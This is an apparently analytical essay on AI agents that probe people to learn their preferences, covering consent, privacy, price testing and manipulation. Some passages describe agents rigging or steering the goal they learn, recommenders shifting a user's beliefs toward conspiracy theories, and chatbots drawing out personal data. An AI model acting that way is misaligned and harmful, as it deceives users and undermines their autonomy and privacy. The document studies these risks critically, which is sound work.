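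An answer may shape later preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which experimenters swapped people's answers and attributed the new answers to them. Swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and reversed answers about politics shifted voting intentions. These experiments are stronger evidence than the traditional one, in which people rate some items, choose between two of them and rate them again. People usually rate the chosen item higher the second time. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe a serious flaw that Chen and Risen had identified. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals more about what someone already liked, so the two items' ratings can move apart even if the preference never changed. Swapping the choice avoids this problem because the person didn't make the choice that the experimenters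 attribute to them.

An agent can check for constructed preferences by asking again later or in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a preference more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. These checks require more questions. They may also miss some constructed preferences, since a traveller who has talked themselves into liking aisle seats might pass all of them.

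Wording can also change an answer without changing the preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short drives in a game that awarded points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Someone might prefer the drive that had earned more points so far, or the one with better decisions. The researchers tried to make people judge by whichever standard the learning algorithm assumed, without changing what they wanted. Training people on a standard worked well, but the effect didn't always carry over to a new task. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

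### Teaching, performing and resisting

People who notice a probe may answer with the agent's future behaviour in mind. Dragan describes a task with two equally good destinations. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so a robot that is watching may never learn that the other is just as good. A teacher visits both to show the robot that they are equally good, even though this is a worse way to do the task.

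In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of behaviour in 750 people using a custom music player. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used those buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. People who expected personalised recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers.

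In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they didn't want many more like them. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. A platform that treats every skipped song as a dislike will misjudge what these people like, and testing more songs on them won't fix that.

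People may also give the answer they think the system ought to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their responses would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement because they wanted it to learn certain norms. Such answers may be useful to designers who want to know how the system should behave, but they are misleading as predictions of how those people behave themselves.

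### What people learn from repeated probes

Repeated probing also lets people learn how the agent works. Suppose drivers discover that a car which edges over will back off if they hold their speed. Yielding drivers who used to slow down 90% of the time might now do so only 40% of the time, while the others still slow down 20% of the time. The information gain from a nudge would fall from 0.40 bits to about 0.03, so the car would learn almost nothing while taking the same risk.

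There is little direct evidence on how people respond to an agent that keeps probing them. The closest evidence comes from economic games. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people act more selfishly when some players are artificial, and try to exploit those players. Drivers may similarly take advantage of a cautious self-driving car, although a real collision would hurt them too.

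Repeated contact with an AI can also shift people's judgements. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy while interacting with a biased AI system they believed was human. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. The AI was giving its own judgements and not probing anyone, but an agent that repeatedly offers opinions and records people's reactions may also end up partly measuring its own influence.

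### How an agent can gain by steering what it learns

An agent that learns its goal from a person, and is scored on how well it achieves that goal, can raise its score by learning a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles the goal. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. What the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on how the parents would answer:

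| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Can the child rig or influence the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Influence only |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Both |

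A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which goal it will end up with. With two goals, this means that

Σ_h P(h | policy) × P(goal | h)

is the same for every policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and h is a complete record of actions and observations. The condition must also hold from every later point in the interaction. The first two rows of the table meet it, because the child has a 50% chance of "banker" from either parent.

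Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. The facts about the world must determine the right goal, or at least its probability, and the agent's actions can only help to reveal those facts:

P(goal | h) = Σ_μ P(goal | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ stands for a possible state of the world. In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is a fact the child can discover. The second row fails because the parents may disagree, in which case the child's choice of which parent to ask determines whether banking or medicine is the right goal.

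In the third row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal is. The child still asks her, because 10 minus 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. The child accepts a certain loss under both goals just to get the easier one. The question also fails the basic test for a probe, because the child already knows the answer.

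Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem in which an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money. Its scoring rule treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked, so it expected 4.9 points. Under the goal it would have learned by asking, this choice scored −0.1. An agent can therefore influence what it learns by not asking, as well as by asking.

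An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch to earn the point if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will flip the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

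One remedy is to base the goal on what the person would have said if the agent had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written down an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write down a goal itself, but that doesn't change the one it was told to pursue. However, designers must settle a great deal in advance, because an agent can almost certainly rig a process that people can correct while it runs. Constructed preferences are a further difficulty, because the person may have no answer until someone asks the question.

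If an agent could also change people, rewarding it for information gain would give it a different incentive, to make them more predictable. A car could reduce its uncertainty about other drivers by frightening them all into braking.

### Preferences that the agent can shift

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions change what people want. In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. His reactions at the time add up to −100 after one theory, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises this total does best by converting him if it plans for more than two steps.

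Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if he started out as a sceptic. If he started out as a believer, the system would try to keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Planning only one step ahead would remove the incentive to convert him, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets an immediate click but damages trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either encourage influence that people would object to or make the agent too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective allows influence only if the result is at least as good as the agent doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. The examples use invented numbers, so they show how bad incentives can arise but not how often they do.

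Their definition of influence covers any change from how someone's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. A question that helps a traveller decide between a window and an aisle seat counts as influence under this definition, so banning all influence would rule out many useful questions.

### Where probing becomes manipulation

The structure of someone's preferences can't always show whether influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem welcome, such as one where Bob dreads his first swimming lesson and loves every later one. To judge a probe, we also need to know why the agent chose it and how it influences the person. We can reasonably call a probe manipulation when the agent chooses it partly to change the person, and the change depends on hiding something from them or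 bypassing their judgement.

A leading question such as "You'd rather have the direct flight, wouldn't you?" may just be carelessly worded, but it is a poor way to learn what someone prefers. Suppose 90% of travellers who prefer the direct flight say so when asked a neutral question, and 10% of the others also say they prefer it. With the leading question, those figures become 95% and 70%. If both preferences are equally common, the neutral question yields 0.53 bits of information about a traveller's preference, and the leading one yields only 0.09. An agent that knows this and still chooses the leading question must have a goal other than information. If it earns more from direct flights, it is probably trying to get the traveller to say yes.

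A temptation can be a genuine probe and still be wrong. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the assistant offers her a pizza to see whether her resolve holds. The offer counts as a probe because the assistant wouldn't make it if it already knew. But if she accepts, she has broken her resolution because of the test, and the assistant still doesn't know what she would have done if left alone. It could have asked openly whether she still wanted it to refuse such requests. If it made the offer to earn a commission on the pizza, it is manipulating her.

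Testing someone's view by arguing against it is easier to defend. Suppose a user says they have decided to leave their job, and the assistant gives the strongest honest case for staying. The user may change their mind, but they can examine the reasons and reject them. The assistant should say that it is testing the decision and be willing to accept either outcome. It becomes manipulative if it makes claims it has reason to think are false or hides the good reasons for leaving. If the user has considered the argument and still wants to leave, further pressure can only be an attempt to change their decision.

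## What probing costs people, and who pays

A probe can burden or harm people even when it doesn't change their preferences. Most often, it takes up their time and attention. Some probes put people at physical risk, as when a car edges towards a distracted driver. Others give people worse service during a test, as happened to the TikTok users who stayed on the older feed and the Claude Code users who got shorter plans. A probe can also expose private details, weaken someone's bargaining position, or make them less willing to trust whoever approaches them next. Often, the people affected in these ways are not the ones who benefit from the answer.

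### Several agents, one person

Someone who runs several agents at once can answer only one of them at a time, so each question may delay the others. The usual calculation leaves out this delay because it subtracts a penalty for each question as if only one agent were asking.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation mathematically. In their main example, each agent handles one purchase for the same manager and lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

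The model has one cost for interrupting the manager and another for the time the manager spends answering. If an agent finds the fact in the records and withdraws its question, the manager no longer has to answer but has already been interrupted. Each search also has a cost, as does each period a task remains unfinished.

Suppose the manager is always available and three agents have only their missing facts left to find. Each period of delay costs 4 points for agent A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. One search has a 75% chance of finding A's fact and a 10% chance of finding B's, but C's fact isn't in the records. The expected total costs are:

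| Agents with a missing fact | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first. B will then probably have to wait another period, but that loses only 1 point. If C is added, the manager should answer B first, because C will need the manager's next free period. If the manager answers A first, B will probably need that period too. If the manager answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own fact, so only C will need the period.

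This is why no ranking that scores each agent separately can always be optimal. Each score would depend only on that agent's urgency and its chance of finding the answer. A's values are the same in both rows, and so are B's, so the scores would put the two agents in the same order both times, which must be wrong in one of them.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates, for each pair of tasks, how many more points are lost when the tasks share one manager than when each has its own. Suppose two agents can get their facts only from a manager who is free half the time, and each period of delay loses 4 points for one agent and 1 for the other. The less urgent agent will wait two extra periods on average, so the loss from sharing is 2 points.

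In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It cost 18.2% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 30.6% less than asking in random order, and 28.7% less than a rule under which each agent finished its other work, searched once and then asked.

Most of these savings seem to come from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The full method saved only another 1.1% over a version that made this choice well for each task but ignored how the tasks delayed one another. Coordination mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it saved 12.1%.

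The savings also don't measure how much attention the manager was spared, because much of the total penalty came from delay. In the 864 cases, the penalty was 0.1 points for an interruption and 0.5 for an answer, but between 0.5 and 4 for each period of delay. A good policy can even ask more, because an agent with other work to do may be right to ask at once and keep working while the manager answers. In one example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of such work.

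No people took part in the research. In a further test, language models did the purchasing work and a script supplied the manager's answers. The full method had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one. These results help with scheduling questions, but finding out how much an interruption burdens managers would require studying real ones.

### Personal details

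People can lose privacy through a probe without noticing. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four ways of behaving. The ordinary version had no instructions to collect personal data. Of the three versions that tried to collect it, one simply asked, one gave useful help first, and one also offered sympathy and reassurance.

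Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal, and more than 80% responded to every request. Among people asked to fill in a voluntary form in exchange for a more personalised chat, only 24% disclosed anything, and 6% answered every item. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

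The blunt chatbot and the one that helped first collected the most data, but people considered them riskier and were more likely to lie to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 of the participants they checked had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of those two kinds of chatbot, and only 4 to the sympathetic kind. The sympathetic chatbot collected less data, but still significantly more than the ordinary one, and people trusted the two equally.

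This suggests that recognising a probe gives people some protection. They could see that the blunt chatbot was collecting their data, so some gave it false answers. The sympathetic chatbot asked for data about as often, but its questions seemed a natural part of the conversation. That made its probing harder to recognise, and probably more dangerous if the operator needs accurate answers.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects what people reveal, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. It is less clear how much people would tell a malicious chatbot outside a study, since the participants were paid and may have trusted the researchers. On the other hand, the language models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at getting people to reveal information.

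Many people already tell ordinary chatbots things they consider private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. An operator that wanted such details might only need to have its chatbot ask a follow-up question.

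### Price tests on groceries

A shopper's bargaining position depends partly on the shop not knowing how much they would pay. A random price test reduces that uncertainty.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how Groundwork, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union investigated Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time, and sent in screenshots of the prices. They did this for five shops in four cities. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable records.

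About 74% of the items had more than one price. The gap between the lowest and highest price for those items averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of a basket varied by about 7% on average.

At another Washington Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The investigators couldn't tell why. One possible purpose is to measure how much a bigger apparent discount increases sales.

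The investigators found no sign that Instacart set prices according to who the shopper was. Age, race, gender, income and past use of the service didn't explain the price differences. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to prices at random, and that the tests measured how sensitive consumers were to prices "at a macro level". The evidence therefore supports the narrower complaint that shops could use what they learned from shoppers to raise prices for shoppers as a group.

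In an invented example, a shop buys crackers for $3 a box and sells them for $4. In a test, 100 people buy them at $4, and 97 people in an equally large group buy them at $4.40. The shop's profit is $100 from the first group and $135.80 from the second, so it raises the price for everyone. The 97 people who paid the higher price gave the shop evidence for making it permanent. If they had known about the test, they could have refused to buy.

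A test can also lead to lower prices, which is how Instacart defended the practice. Cutting the price of the crackers to $3.60 would make the shop more money if at least 167 people bought them instead of 100. So the effect on shoppers depends on the product and on what the shop wants. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart told retailers that its pricing software, Eversight, could raise sales by 1–3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2–5%. Retailers were paying for those gains, but the figures don't show whether average prices rose.

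Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of an annual grocery bill of $17,424. A family would lose roughly that much only if it consistently got the highest prices instead of the lowest, which is unlikely in short tests with random assignment. Instacart rejected the estimate partly for this reason. The evidence that prices differed is much stronger than the evidence for how much this cost a typical family.

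Instacart had told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Once shoppers found out, the tests hurt Instacart too. On 17 December 2025, Godoy reported for Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and its shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading. Five days later, Instacart ended all item price tests. It acknowledged that they had left some people "questioning the prices they see", as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers had been able to buy the tests since 2023, but Instacart wouldn't say how many customers the tests had affected.

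Lawmakers have since focused on prices based on personal data. In April 2026, Maryland became the first US state to ban grocers from using such data to set higher prices, according to the Maryland governor's office. New Jersey's governor signed a similar law in July, most of which takes effect in August 2027 (Tonsager, *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle and New York City followed in October and November.

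These laws may not cover tests like Instacart's. The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) prohibits varying grocery prices on the basis of personal data, and Maryland's bill refers to a "personalized price", according to Grocery Dive (2026). A randomly assigned price doesn't clearly fit either description. Yet shops can use random tests to find out which products people will keep buying at a higher price, and then charge everyone more for them.

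### Work for people who never signed up

Two university studies that caused an outcry in 2021 burdened people who had no relationship with the researchers, unlike Instacart's shoppers, who were its customers. Humans designed both studies, but AI agents could send similar probes in much greater numbers.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Developers called maintainers review each proposed change, or patch. In 2020 the researchers tested how well maintainers would spot such flaws by sending them a handful of patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs, but most would have introduced a flaw. The maintainers rejected or ignored all the flawed patches.

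Reviewing those few patches took little work compared with what followed. In April 2021 maintainers received more poor patches from the same research group and suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed removing earlier ones. Developers no longer trusted the source, so they re-examined 435 of the university's past patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. The review had some benefit, but it mostly confirmed that old work was sound.

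The researchers apologised in an open letter and withdrew their paper from the conference that had accepted it. They wrote that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches. They also acknowledged wasting the maintainers' effort.

The other study, by researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities, examined how websites handle requests for personal data under European and Californian privacy law. The team sent website owners automated emails from invented people, asking how they would handle such a request. Some of the emails cited a section of California's civil code and a deadline for replying. Many owners took this as a legal threat. Some, including people with small personal sites that the Californian law probably didn't cover, consulted lawyers.

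Jonathan Mayer, the senior researcher at Princeton, apologised in December 2021 and took responsibility. The team stopped sending the emails, told recipients they could ignore the earlier message, and said it would delete the replies.

The Princeton emails show that a probe can take almost no effort to send but a lot of time to deal with. If a program emails 1,000 website owners and each spends half an hour working out what to do, together they lose 500 hours, which the sender's budget doesn't include. Probes like these can also harm people who had no part in them. The ban affected other contributors at the University of Minnesota, and a website owner who has received one fake privacy request may be slower to answer a real one.

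### Who gains from the answer

The person who bears the cost of a probe may or may not benefit from what the agent learns:

| Probe | Who bears the cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant asks which flight to book | The traveller | The traveller |
| A car edges over to test a driver | Mostly the other driver | The people in the car |
| A shop tests a clearer checkout page | Visitors who get the worse page | Later visitors and the shop |
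| A shop tests how much people will pay | Shoppers who see the higher price, and later shoppers if prices rise | The shop |
| A chatbot draws out personal details | The user | The operator |

When the person being probed is also the one who benefits, the agent can directly compare the benefit with the time and effort the probe takes. When later users benefit too, a probe can be worthwhile in total and still leave everyone who undergoes it worse off. Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 users a question that takes a minute to answer. Their answers improve a feature that all 100,000 of its users will use once, saving each of them six seconds. The question takes 1,000 minutes in total and saves 10,000, but each person who answered loses a net 54 seconds.

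In general, suppose a probe costs each of n people an amount c and later gives each of N people, including those n, a benefit g. It is worthwhile in total if

N × g > n × c

but everyone who undergoes it loses if c > g. Both are true in the example for any question that takes between 6 seconds and 10 minutes to answer.

The result changes if people keep using the service. Someone who uses the improved feature 20 times saves two minutes, more than the minute they spent answering. This is a reasonable defence of small tests on regular users, provided that the improvement reaches them and the same people don't keep getting the worse version. This defence doesn't cover the Linux maintainers or the driver in the next lane, who may never use what the agent learned. The operator could pay them, since the total gain is larger than their loss, but a larger total gain doesn't ensure that it will.

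Adding up burdens this way works best when they are small and similar. We can reasonably compare a minute of one person's time with a few seconds of many other people's. It is much harder to justify a serious injury to one driver by adding up the seconds that thousands of passengers save.

A probe can also look like a success to an operator that counts only its own profit, even when it causes a net loss overall. In the crackers example, raising the price increases the shop's profit by $35.80 for every 100 people who used to buy them. The 97 who still buy pay $38.80 more in total. The 3 who stop buying lose up to 40 cents each, because they valued the crackers at somewhere between the old price and the new one. Shoppers therefore lose between $38.80 and $40, more than the shop gains, even before counting the cost of the test.

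## When probing needs consent

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to take part in something after learning what it involves. Open probes usually allow it. For example, a traveller who doesn't want to tell an assistant which flight they prefer can ignore the question. Covert probes remove that choice, because people can't refuse a test they don't know about.

### The parts of informed consent

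The standard account of consent to research comes from a US national commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people the purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits of the research, and that they can ask questions and withdraw at any time. They must explain this in a way that suits the person and make sure the person has understood, and this duty grows with the risk. The agreement must also be free of threats, improper rewards and undue pressure.

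Telling people everything about a test can change its result. A driver who hears that a car is about to test whether he is paying attention will start paying attention. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some details if the research can't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must still answer direct questions truthfully, and they can't withhold details merely because disclosure would be inconvenient. Unlike the target of a covert probe, people in these studies usually know that they are taking part and that they will learn some of the study's features only at the end.

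### Why most company tests fall outside the rules

The Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations that puts these principles into practice, covers research on people that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through an intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information a researcher uses. Interventions include changing someone's surroundings for research.

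Many covert probes, including hiding posts from someone's feed, would fit that definition of an intervention. The Common Rule doesn't cover most company tests because no federal department funds or regulates them as research. When the government revised the rule, it decided against extending it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). State law can go further. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

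A company can also argue that its test isn't research because it aims to improve one product rather than add to general knowledge. This argument is plausible for a test of button colours, but less so when the company publishes its findings in a scientific journal.

Even university research can go ahead without consent if a company handles the users' data. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) reports an experiment with Covid-19 vaccination ads on Meta's A/B testing platform. The University of Texas at Austin's review board declared the study exempt and approved it without participants' consent, because the researchers saw only totals and Meta kept the data on individuals. People's protection therefore depends on who pays for the research and who holds the data, even if the same thing is done to them.

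The distinction between research and ordinary practice also fits AI agents poorly. The Belmont Report describes practice as done solely for the good of a particular patient or client. When a self-driving car edges towards another driver, the purpose is to learn what that driver will do in the next few seconds. This isn't research, because it doesn't seek general knowledge, but it isn't meant to help the driver either. The commission expressly declined to make policy on social experiments and left them to a later body.

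### An argument against covert probing

The case for requiring consent can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. An agent that changes someone's situation in order to learn about them makes that person the subject of an experiment.
2. Nobody may make a person the subject of an experiment unless that person has agreed first.
3. Using a service or a road doesn't count as agreeing.

If all three are true, covert probing is wrong however useful the result. But there are serious objections to each of them.

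### People probe each other constantly

Changing someone's situation to learn about them is not enough to make them an experimental subject. A person might mention a friend's former partner to see whether the friend is still upset, or a driver might creep forward at a junction to see whether anyone will give way. Nobody thinks the friend or the other driver is an experimental subject.

One reply is that a person's probes are occasional and soon forgotten, whereas an agent can run the same probe on a million people, store every reaction and use the results to change how it treats the next million. That is much closer to a systematic investigation. Probing between friends is also fairly mutual, because the friend knows who is asking and can ask something back or take offence. A driver beside an automated car doesn't know what the company records or whom to complain to.

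These replies support the narrower premise that people become subjects when an agent probes them systematically and its operator keeps the results for use beyond the encounter. Although the nudge would feel the same to the driver, a car that nudged one driver and discarded what it learned after merging would not make that driver a subject, while a fleet that uploaded every reaction to improve its planner would.

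The narrower premise doesn't cover everything that can be wrong with a covert probe. A chatbot that feigns sympathy to find out one user's income wrongs that user even if the operator learns nothing about anyone else. Deceiving someone for gain is wrong whether or not they count as a research subject.

### Consent is not always required for research

The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if a study involves no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead without a waiver, and wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) notes that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would make the trials impracticable. One reason is that a trial limited to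 volunteers may not show how a policy would work when everyone is subject to it.

Companies and governments also impose untested policies on people without asking. Meyer (2015) argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following intuition and giving everyone version A. She calls the tendency to see risk in the experiment but not in the untested policy the "A/B illusion".

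Pearson Education tested three versions of its teaching software on students at different schools. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and one displayed none. Critics condemned the experiment, although apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software, which had no messages. The students without messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had added encouragement for everyone, it might have made the software worse without knowing it.

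Suppose a new feature has a 30% chance of being harmful. If a company launches it to a million people, it exposes an expected 300,000 people to a harmful feature. If the company tries it on 50,000 people first, and the test reliably detects any harm, the expected number is 15,000. The company asks nobody for consent in either case.

This is a good defence of many A/B tests, but it has limits. Researchers get a waiver from a board that is supposed to be independent of them, whereas a company that skips consent is excusing itself. The comparison with untested policies also works only if the company could defend giving each version to everyone. A company could hardly defend giving all its users a dummy safety button like the one New York accuses TikTok of testing. The holdout group on TikTok's older feed is a doubtful case too, because the company had introduced the newer feed to reduce harm.

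A covert random test can also remove a check that people would have on a policy applied openly to everyone. If a shop raises the price of eggs for all its customers, they can compare it with the old price, complain or go elsewhere. In Instacart's tests, each shopper saw one price and had no reason to suspect that someone else was paying less.

### Some people knowingly join a practice that includes probing

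A poker player can't reasonably complain that an opponent raised the bet to see how she would react, because testing opponents is part of the game. Haggling is similar. Players and hagglers don't agree to each probe, but they know what kinds to expect and can leave.

But their agreement covers only what the practice allows. The poker player hasn't agreed to a hidden camera behind her chair. Drivers expect others to creep forward to get in, but they probably don't expect the car in front to brake just to see whether they are paying attention, as Sadigh and colleagues' simulated car did. Many people also have no other way of getting to work, so the fact that they drive is weak evidence that they accept whatever happens on the road.

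A website's terms of service are an even poorer substitute for agreement. A sentence about "improving our services" doesn't describe a particular test or its risks, so users aren't informed. Few people read the terms, and bystanders never see them, so there is little comprehension. Leaving may mean losing touch with friends or giving up years of photographs, which makes the agreement less voluntary.

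The argument is therefore strongest against systematic probes that people have no reason to expect, and that either carry more than everyday risk or include something the operator couldn't defend doing to everyone. It doesn't justify banning every covert probe.

### Do people object to experiments?

People might refuse tests that companies assume they would agree to if asked. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence of this from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a decision-maker who adopted policy A, adopted policy B or ran a randomised experiment to compare them, then rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5.

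In one story, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 and putting it on a poster scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74. The stories did not mention consent, but in the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained that the people affected had not agreed or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint.

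*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment when they object to one of the options it might assign. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. If an experiment randomly gives each person a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert, 60% will object to it, although only 30% object to each dessert and nobody objects to experiments as such.

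The figures for Meyer and colleagues' self-driving car story fit this explanation. One policy drew objections from 11.5% of the people who read about it, and the other from 19%. The experiment drew objections from 28%, slightly below the 30.5% expected if no one disliked both policies. When Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated an average score of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less-liked policy. In the six studies of *Critical Condition* (2019), the same three researchers found that people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the company deceived participants and did not get their consent.

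That re-analysis had to estimate what each person would have thought of the policy they hadn't read about. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, instead asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment:

| Scenario | Average score for each person's less-liked policy | Average score for the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
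|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In every scenario except self-driving cars, the experiment scored below even the less-liked policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for. Across the five scenarios, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate without objecting to either policy. But 37% thought the experiment was the best option.

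Some of those objections may be reasonable. In the drug story, a doctor decides to randomise his own patients. Dietvorst and colleagues had already pointed out that this might be an illegal, unsupervised medical trial, whereas prescribing one of the drugs would not be.

It is also unclear how general people's dislike of experiments is. Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, ran seven studies with 5,200 people in several countries. The dislike appeared when they exactly repeated an earlier study, but not in six versions with changed wording, recruitment or questions, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*.

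In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the exact repeat had confirmed the effect. They objected that the other six studies changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered, and that some measures still showed aversion. Participants might also have stopped paying attention, because they had to read long descriptions of several hospitals and rate each one in six ways.

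The evidence suggests that some people dislike experiments even when they accept every option being compared, but how many do depends heavily on the setting and the wording. Vogt and colleagues found that between 28% and 57% of people rated medical and public health experiments below whichever of the two options they liked less, depending on the scenario and on whether the participants were clinicians or laypeople.

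People may also act differently when a decision is real. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) reports a German study on ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants judged an experiment the morally best option. When another group's choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a group of 75 policy experts and practitioners. However, better information could earn them money in a later prediction task. They were also choosing for other people, so the results don't show that they would agree to be in an experiment themselves.

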